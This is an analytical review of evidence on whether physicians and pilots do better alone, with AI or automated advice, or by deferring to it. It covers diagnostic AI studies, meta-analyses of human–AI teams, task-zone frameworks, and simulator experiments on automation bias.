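Another comparison used 56 difficult cases. A Microsoft system diagnosed them correctly about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case.

These are large gaps, but some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. The physicians in the Microsoft study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Those compared with AMIE talked to actors by text chat, which few doctors use to examine patients. The insulin result comes from a randomised trial with real patients, though it may be due more to frequent contact than to better judgement. However, Medical Economics notes that most of the studies reviewed in the essay did not cover reasoning models, a more capable kind of language model that appeared in late 2024. Many of the results may therefore understate what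 AI can do now.

All of these studies compare AI alone with physicians alone. They support the essay's first claim, but they can't show what happens when a doctor can overrule the AI. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues comes closer to showing this. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

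In their reply to Wachter's criticisms, which he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues. It covered 461 real patient visits in which an AI system questioned the patient online and drafted treatment recommendations before a physician took over. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the physicians' (77.1% against 67.1%). Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat this as a case of AI outperforming doctors who had its help. But Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the physicians had read the AI's recommendations, and the reviewers could see which recommendations came from the AI. The reviewers also preferred the physician's decision in 11.3% of visits and the AI's in 20.8%, so someone who could tell when to follow the AI and when to overrule it would have done better than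 the AI alone.

The essay also cites chess as a precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years a person working with a program could still beat the program alone. By 2017 the programs played better without human help. Chess is a favourable example for the essay's argument, however, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical program may have no record that the patient failed to swallow her tablets.

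### AI alone against people working with AI

The essay's claim about pairs relies mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the paper compares the pair with whichever did better alone, which is harder to beat than the person alone.

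They report differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative value means the pair did worse.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
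| – when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that create something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gap was largest when the AI was better than the person, which Emanuel and his co-authors expect to be the case in medicine.

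Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks that one research team studied using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, professionals are worst at judging when to override the AI on the tasks where they most need its help.

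People could produce the figure of −0.54 without being hostile to algorithms. Someone who follows a better adviser on a random half of the cases and her own judgement on the rest will score about halfway between her own score and the adviser's, and so below the adviser. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so whenever she rejected correct advice, the final decision was wrong. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

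The results also varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. A hospital with no other evidence can reasonably start by assuming the average result, but that average is a poor prediction for a particular ward.

Newer experiments give a similar average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. Pairs did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. Vaccaro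 and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that their checks of the agents' work were small.

The essay also cites a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies. As quoted in Medical Economics, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the same review and adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams surpassed both clinicians and AI less often than expected. This finding is weaker than the essay's claim. If a team merely fails to beat the AI, the physician may be adding cost without doing harm.

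### Replies to the argument

Some critics dispute that AI alone already gives better care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations and that others contradict its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Emanuel replied that the essay is a forecast for four years from now. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but a forecast gives no reason to stop doctors overriding AI today. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features.

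Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a related problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Most of the studies measure steps in care, such as taking a history or following a guideline, and better steps do not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it cannot show how AI alone would have done, but it does show why a high score for history-taking is weak evidence about outcomes.

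Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it, but he doubts whether AI can get those facts from patients. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when lay people described them than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people were relaying someone else's symptoms, so "worst headache of their life" could become a "bad headache". The criticism is reasonable, but the actors in the AMIE study were also presenting symptoms that were not their own.

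In reply, other researchers accept that AI may perform better alone but question whether adding a person must make the results worse. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's first analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included such feedback. With feedback, human–AI pairs scored slightly above the better partner working alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly below (*g* = −0.17).

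If this holds up, part of the loss comes from testing people who had no chance to learn when the AI errs. The evidence is thin, though, because neither figure differs reliably from zero and no experiment directly compared people with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues say that such experiments are still needed. Medicine may also resemble the experiments without feedback more than those with it, because doctors often learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

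Pairs also already do well in some tasks. *human ai collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade-press article, reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated texts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave high marks for medical validity to an estimated 85.4% of AI drafts that a physician had revised, 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by AI alone. This fits Vaccaro's finding of better results in tasks that involve creating something. AI alone was also no better than physicians at this task, so the essay's claim about pairs would not apply to it.

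The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI systems make complementary errors. But pooling independent opinions is different from giving one doctor the last word. The study supports asking for the doctor's opinion before she sees the AI's, and provides little evidence on whether she should be able to overrule the AI.

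The medical associations' replies mostly concern the argument's scope. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should only support clinical decisions, and the AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Whyte told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that doing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Wachter makes a similar point by comparing doctors to hotel doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year.

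Both sides can be right, because a physician can comfort a frightened patient, explain the choices and operate without having the power to change the AI's diagnosis. The essay's argument applies only to that power, and only for tasks that consist of gathering information and deciding.

Neal and Vinod Khosla's business interests are a reason to check which studies they chose. Neal runs Curai Health, a medical AI company, and Vinod has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents doctors, whose work is at stake. Neither interest makes an argument wrong, and Vaccaro's analysis does not depend on who cites it.

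UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that human clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot accept risk on a patient's behalf or answer for the outcome. This objection also limits the scope of the case that scepticism is a deficit, without disputing the accuracy figures. A doctor could follow the AI by default, override it only in broken-leg cases (where the doctor knows a decisive fact that the AI does not), and still take responsibility for the decision.

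## The case that it depends on the task and the system around the professional

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues compared, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at identifying birds but not at detecting fake hotel reviews. Some researchers conclude from results like these that whether doubting an adviser is a skill or a deficit depends on the circumstances, but they disagree about which circumstances matter. Some look at the task, especially whether the professional and the adviser make different mistakes. Others, from *human factors* (the study of how people work with machines), look at workload, attention and design, most of which the professional can't change.

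### Four zones

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu published a framework for medicine in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They classify clinical tasks by how accurate the clinician and the AI are relative to each other and by how complementary their errors are. This gives four zones with different workflows, roughly as follows.

| Zone | When it applies | Workflow | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-dominant | The clinician is clearly better, and the AI catches few of her errors | She decides without the AI's advice | Judging whether a confused patient can safely go home |
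| AI-dominant | The AI is clearly better, and she catches few of its errors | The AI decides, and nobody reviews each output | Adjusting insulin doses |
| Hybrid review | Each catches some of the other's errors, and she can often tell who is right | She sees the AI's output and weighs it against her own view | Classifying growths in the bowel |
| Disagreement resolution | Each catches some of the other's errors, but neither can tell who is right | They judge separately, and a further opinion or test settles any disagreement | Reading a chest X-ray |

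People on both sides could accept this table, though Emanuel and his co-authors would put many more tasks in the AI-dominant row than the AMA would. Abdulnour, who teaches trainees to verify before they trust, told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that his own reliance and scepticism depend on the task.

There is good evidence that hybrid review can work. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from 504 colonoscopy videos, with and without an AI's advice. The advice shifted their diagnoses towards the AI's about twice as strongly when the AI was right as when it was wrong (odds ratios of 3.48 and 1.85). The endoscopists and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The endoscopists seemed to exercise calibrated scepticism by weighing their own reliability against the AI's in each case.

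Where the clinician can't do that, a disagreement is harder to use. If the clinician always sides with whichever party is right more often, the pair is only as accurate as that party. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general proof that overall accuracy alone is not enough to make a pair better than both its members. The pair also needs information about the particular case.

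*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a workflow in which a clinician and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second clinician breaks the tie. If each clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors, the second clinician is needed in 26% of cases and the final answer is right 92.8% of the time. A majority vote of three clinicians would be right 89.6% of the time.

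By the same arithmetic, with clinicians who are right 80% of the time, this workflow beats the AI alone only until the AI reaches about 94% accuracy. Overlapping errors lower that limit. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the workflow does worse than the AI alone when the people are less accurate than the AI and their errors strongly overlap with each other's and with the AI's.

A professional and an AI often make some of the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who overlooks this and counts the shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor might be right 84.1% of the time alone, while an AI that sees only some of the findings she has already used is right 76% of the time. If she treats its output as an independent opinion and trusts it fully, her accuracy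 in this model falls to 82.9%, compared with 83.7% if she gives it half the weight. Blanket scepticism is therefore better than full trust in this case, but ignoring the AI would be better still.

### Who assigns the zone, and for how long

A clinician can't easily work out the zone herself, because she sees too few cases and often doesn't find out the right answer. A hospital could work it out by having its clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately. Suppose the AI is five percentage points more accurate and the two disagree on 15% of cases. The hospital would need about 470 cases with confirmed answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for common conditions but much harder for a rare disease.

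Developers and hospitals have to contribute too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers define a system's intended use, document its limits and validate updates, while hospitals evaluate it locally and monitor it. Clinicians would still interpret its output for each patient. Under this scheme, it would be sensible for the hospital to decide which zone a task belongs in, since a developer gains from calling it AI-dominant and a profession gains from calling it human-dominant.

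The zone may also differ between patients. In a study of breast screening, an AI decided whether to recall a woman for more tests when it was confident, and radiologists read the uncertain scans. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that the AI would decide for nearly 20% of women without a radiologist. Younger women with denser breasts were more likely to need a radiologist. But referring the uncertain scans to radiologists helps less because they also made more mistakes on those scans, as one of the researchers told AuntMinnie in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

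Any assignment of tasks to zones goes out of date as models improve. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People treated the two models much alike, giving the information from each only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it, whereas Llama was at the border of the zone where a person still adds something. A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore move a task into another zone without anyone behaving differently.

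*The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) likewise holds that the division of work and the interface must change as AI improves, and predicts that both will be hardest to settle in a "zone of uncertainty". A hospital would have to repeat its test after each substantial update and whenever its patients or equipment changed. That becomes difficult once a task is AI-dominant, because clinicians who no longer do the task can't supply a fair comparison. If a new scanner made the AI less accurate, for instance, the task might stop being AI-dominant without the hospital ever finding out.

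In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a related problem that they call the "dominance trap". When the AI is much better than the clinicians, they correct it less often, so the pair may do no better than the AI alone, even when the clinicians could have caught some of its errors. They also found that a pair could do better than either the person or the AI alone, despite some automation bias, if the two made errors on different cases.

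### Reliance as a product of workload, attention and design

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey is the standard statement of the human-factors view. They connected automation bias with *complacency*, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and argued that both come largely from how people divide their attention. In experiments they reviewed, people caught most failures of an automated system when watching it was their only job, but missed many more when they also had other tasks to do by hand. Automation bias and complacency affected experts as well as novices.

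On this view, someone who misses an error need not have been lazy or gullible, because checking an algorithm's advice takes attention from other work. If the advice is wrong once in 100 cases, each check takes two minutes, and checks catch 60% of errors, a doctor would spend more than five and a half hours checking for each error she caught. She might do more good by spending that time examining patients. The psychologist Neville Moray made a similar point about complacency when he argued that a person may check a very reliable system as often as is sensible and still miss a rare failure.

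Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) apply this view to medicine in *Clinician in the loop*. They describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces liability if the tool was right. They object that rules requiring a clinician to approve AI output shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

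*The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (Neil Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises an article in *The Lancet* in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight "symbolic reassurance". They want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They add that relying on a person always being available to check may even increase the risk in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

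These arguments about what to expect of people don't show that professionals can never tell good advice from bad. The endoscopists did, though they were reviewing videos in a study rather than running a full clinic. The human-factors view implies that the same doctor may do this well at ten in the morning and poorly at the end of a night shift. If so, a test of her skill in a quiet room is a poor guide to how she will use the adviser at work.

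### Pilots who refused to calibrate their trust

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed three experienced pilots about a tool for choosing where to land when a passenger has a heart attack. They showed the pilots two mock-ups. One displayed nearby airports and flagged facts that deserved attention, such as a storm on the way. The other ranked the airports and recommended one.

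The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the tool didn't know about. One pilot answered that they had to be able to rely on a tool with so much influence on their decisions to recognise such things. Another, asked whether he would worry about missing information or miscalculations, said that if he had to use the tool with those worries, he wouldn't use it at all, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

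All three pilots wanted the tool's reliability settled before an emergency so that they would not have to judge it during one. The two airline pilots also stressed that pilots check everything, and one said "we never trust something blindly". These positions are compatible if most of the checking happens before the emergency. The pilots cared less about how the algorithm worked than about where its data came from, and one suggested links to the original sources. He had diverted only four or five times in twelve years, so he wanted to use the tool on ordinary flights to learn its limits. Storath and colleagues concluded that a tool that unobtrusively shows relevant facts throughout the flight may suit pilots better than one that recommends an airport at the last moment.

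The researchers describe their findings as preliminary. They spoke to only three pilots, who described over a video call what they would do. Still, the pilots' objection is a serious problem for the competence view, because calibration takes time and crews have the least time in an emergency. ECA and IFALPA, which ask pilots for calibrated trust, partly answer the objection because they want that trust to come from certification and training.

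Diversions are also a problem for the four zones. Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Recommendations*, a later paper on the same kind of decision, that most diversions have no inherently right or wrong answer. For comparison, they asked a focus group of pilots what they would do in each scenario and why. Without a right answer, nobody can say whether the pilot or the tool is more accurate, or whether their errors are complementary. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the usual measures, including reliance and performance on the AI's own task, often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

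### Cases the designers did not foresee

The obvious reply to the pilots is that nobody can guarantee that a system will handle conditions its designers never thought of. Engineers can add no-fly zones to the tool once someone has raised them, but something else will be missing, and somebody in the cockpit will have to notice and decide what to do. Storath and colleagues accept this, writing that emergencies are likely to fall outside what the automation can handle and that the human ability to assess new situations is then essential.

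The reply refutes the view that good design makes individual judgement unnecessary, but it does much less to show that telling people to be vigilant will work. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four things a clinician needs for her judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Her employer and the system's designers control most of these.

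The crew of Qantas Flight 32 showed good judgement, but they also had extra pilots and plenty of time. An airline that wants this kind of judgement from an ordinary crew of two has to let them practise without the automation and give them procedures that leave time to think.

### Questions of fact that divide the positions

Some of the dispute is about values. No accuracy study can settle whether a patient is entitled to a decision that a person can explain and answer for. But much of it depends on facts:

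1. How often do experienced professionals follow wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it? If they rarely do, it is reasonable to ask them to be vigilant. If experts do it about as often as novices, the human-factors view gains support.
2. How often do they reject right advice? The deficit view needs this to be common among working professionals, and much of its evidence comes from students and online workers.
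3. Do their rejections fall on wrong advice often enough to beat always following the adviser? The competence view needs this to be true where advisers are already very accurate, or where following wrong advice is much the costlier mistake.
4. Do professionals and advisers make different errors on real cases, and will they still do so as advisers improve? The two middle zones of the framework, hybrid review and disagreement resolution, are useful only if they do.
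5. Does training improve discrimination, or does it only make people warier of all advice?
6. Can a better interface or a lighter workload improve discrimination, and how much time does that cost?
7. How often do cases arise that the designers didn't foresee, and do professionals handle them better than the adviser after years of relying on it?

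## Do pilots accept wrong advice from automation?

Much of what researchers know about how pilots respond to wrong automated advice comes from experiments that NASA sponsored in the 1990s. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led this work and introduced the term automation bias. They used a simulator to test whether experienced airline pilots make omission and commission errors. They also gave students a simpler computer task, which half of them did without automation, so comparing the two groups shows how far the automation causes such errors.

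### The false engine-fire message

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of 25 airline pilots, all used to computerised "glass" cockpits. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, parts of the automation failed without warning, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The flights also included the false fire message described earlier, after which nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

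The pilots knew they should look for more evidence. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded them before the flights of the five other signs they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These answers show that the pilots considered the shutdown the more dangerous choice, at least when they had time to think about it, so they made a commission error by their own standard. This weakens the obvious defence of the shutdowns, that ignoring a real fire would be far worse.

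Some of the pilots justified the shutdown by recalling other signs of fire, which the simulator had never shown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". She thinks experience can work against pilots here, because they tend to see what they expect to see.

People may follow a false message because they never look at the other instruments, because they see normal readings but trust the message more, or because they look without taking in what they see. Pilots who had knowingly overruled normal readings should remember that the readings were normal, so phantom memories of a fire suggest that pilots either didn't look at the readings or didn't take them in.

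The experiment had no comparison group with older equipment, so it can't show how many pilots would have shut down the engine anyway. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with such a comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The gap suggests that automation makes a shutdown more likely, and that a general readiness to act on signs of trouble doesn't fully explain the shutdowns.

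### What accountability changed

Mosier and her colleagues also tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages checking. But the researchers noticed the pattern only when they analysed the results afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

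In a later flight-simulation experiment, holding participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias, according to *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring. However, the participants were students. Airline pilots already answer for every flight, so being held responsible by an experimenter as well may add little. If so, new rules that hold pilots responsible for checking automation may not make them check it more.

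### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 such events over about an hour.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right, so a student who checked them could have caught every error.

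Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of them followed all six, and one followed none.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall. The average numbers of correct responses, some calculated by subtraction from the figures in Skitka's report, were as follows.

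| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. It failed on 12% of events. If students behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop being useful once it failed on about 20%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they would not be in a cockpit.

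A student who did exactly what the aid indicated would have scored 88. The students averaged 88.7, which is too close to 88 to count as better. They gained points by catching some of the aid's errors but lost almost as many through mistakes on events where the aid was right.

#### Did they believe in the aid too much?

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating its reliability can't explain the errors.

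Differences between students are harder to interpret because Skitka's text contradicts her table of correlations. In the table, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). But Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The table is more plausible because it fits her other results, in which students made more errors if they thought the aid improved their accuracy or felt that it relieved them of responsibility.

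Doubt may have protected the more sceptical students, but their low opinion of the aid could also be a result of checking the gauges. A student who kept checking would catch more wrong instructions and therefore report more of them afterwards.

Students with the aid found the session as difficult as the others did and were not significantly better at following the target, so putting more effort into something else does not seem to explain why they neglected the gauges either. This does not fit well with the human-factors account, in which people miss automation failures mainly because they are attending to other tasks. Perhaps having an aid makes people check less even when their performance on other tasks does not improve.

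The airline pilots missed about 55% of unannounced failures and the students about 41%. Their tasks were too different to show that pilots are worse at noticing failures, but there is no evidence in these results that experience helps.

#### Does a second person help?

Airliners have two pilots, and one might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 more students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

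On average, participants followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or about 54%. Teaching students about automation bias reduced these commission errors, but pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. If two people each missed 54% of the wrong instructions and checked independently, only about 29% would get past both, a far larger improvement than the pairs showed.

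A parallel experiment with airline crews found the same kinds of error, and again some pilots remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. The experiment did not include pilots flying alone for comparison. Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect a second pilot's presence alone to solve the problem. A co-pilot who hears the same alert and looks at the same display may be misled in the same way.

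### A recommendation that left out the traffic

In the engine-fire experiment, the pilots could have seen from the instruments that the message was false. Automated advice can also mislead by omitting something that no instrument shows. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots, who each had to divert three simulated flights.

On the flight designed to test over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. A planning tool listed other airports, and for some pilots it recommended Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg and has good ground connections, but the tool did not account for traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also have to divert. When this happened in reality, Hanover ran out of room.

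Sixteen pilots saw recommendations. Eight of them saw the tool only after the airport had closed, and six of these chose Hanover without considering traffic. The other eight could also use the tool earlier in the flight, and three of them made the same mistake. Only one of the eight pilots who used a version without AI made this mistake. It was six times as common among pilots who saw the tool only after the closure as among those without AI, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

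A one-sided test gave a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 2% of the time if the recommendations had no effect. But the researchers compared three AI versions of the tool with the version without AI, and correcting for the three comparisons would put the result just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance.

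Pilots also had other reasons to choose Hanover. Those who asked for the airline's preferences learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. This made the recommendation easier to accept, but it applied to every group, so it can't explain the difference between them. The tool also marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was safe, and half of those who saw such markings without a recommendation also chose Hanover. Some of the effect may have come from the markings.

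Pilots who chose Hanover on the tool's recommendation over-relied on it, but this was not a commission error, because nothing on the display contradicted the advice. Pilots had to think of the traffic themselves, or think to ask air traffic control. The traffic was a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, a relevant fact that the tool did not consider. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it.

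Time pressure doesn't explain the result, because the pilots had no need to hurry and those with recommendations took about as long as those without AI. Among the eight who saw the tool only after the closure, the two who thought of traffic had both set its recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This is weak evidence because there were so few pilots, but it suggests that a recommendation can narrow what people consider even when they think carefully.

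Another flight in the study shows why a comparison group matters. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the tool recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because pilots they had consulted preferred Faro or Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. If all 32 had seen the recommendation, their agreement would have looked like over-reliance, even though most would have chosen Casablanca anyway.

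### Noticing faults by hand and on autopilot

An autopilot usually gives no advice, but it can hide a problem by correcting for it. If ice slowly pushes the nose up, the autopilot pushes it back down, and the aircraft seems to be flying normally. A pilot who takes the steady flight as a sign that all is well risks an omission error.

van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The pilots flew a small twin-engined aircraft in which either one engine slowly lost power or ice built up. Each pilot met both faults twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. No warning sounded for either fault.

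| | By hand | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Average time to notice the ice | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the ice only as the aircraft began to stall | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Flying by hand made no difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure. They noticed the ice about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, but the evidence for a real difference is borderline (*p* = 0.058). The number of pilots who noticed the ice only at the stall, when the wings were already losing lift, is more worrying than the eight-second difference.

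Engine power appeared on a gauge, and 13 pilots first noticed the engine failure there when flying on autopilot, compared with seven when flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the autopilot freed pilots' attention to scan the instruments. The ice, however, had no clear indication on the displays. On autopilot, the main clue was that the control column moved forward as the autopilot corrected for the ice.

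Pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds sooner than those whose hands were elsewhere. Two of these 13 pilots hadn't noticed it before the stall, compared with six of the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Still, a moving column is an obvious physical clue, and many newer aircraft have controls that don't move with the autopilot.

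Two pilots also noticed the ice late when flying by hand. They seem to have corrected for it, much as the autopilot did, without realising.

These results may differ from Skitka's because the two studies automated different tasks. Skitka's students had an aid that monitored the gauges for them, and they watched the gauges less well than students without it. The autopilot in the Delft study took over the steering, which freed the pilot to monitor. The study didn't compare the two kinds of automation directly, and its flights lasted only 8 to 12 minutes, too short to show what happens after hours of uneventful cruising.

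### From simulators to airline flights

Newer research has not yet replaced the experiments of the 1990s. In autumn 2025 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an AI cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots. The researchers wanted to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, and how it affects their workload and situational awareness (DLR, 2025). The results won't show how often pilots follow the assistant when it is wrong.

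A 2025 laboratory study, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured how often people accept wrong advice from automation, though it did not specifically test pilots. Participants followed an aid's recommendation to turn left or right 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. They were not following it blindly, but they were only about 1.8 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. At those rates, always following the aid would be more accurate than the participants' own choices if the aid were right more than about 64% of the time.

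The engine-fire result is unlikely to be due to which pilots happened to take part. If only 70% of airline pilots would shut down an engine after a false fire message, the chance that at least 24 out of 25 would do so is less than one in 500. But the result rests on a single kind of false alarm, and pilots might respond differently to a message about fuel or navigation. The diversion result has the same weakness, and its groups of eight are too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect.

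Staged failures are also far more frequent than real ones. Skitka's students faced 12 in about an hour, while an airline pilot may go years without a false fire message. People generally become worse at spotting a problem as it becomes rarer, so the experiments may understate how often pilots would miss one on real flights. On the other hand, pilots may be quicker to shut down an engine in a simulator than with passengers on board. A mistake in a simulator kills nobody, and airline pilots use them mainly to practise emergencies, so they may take a fire message as the start of a drill.

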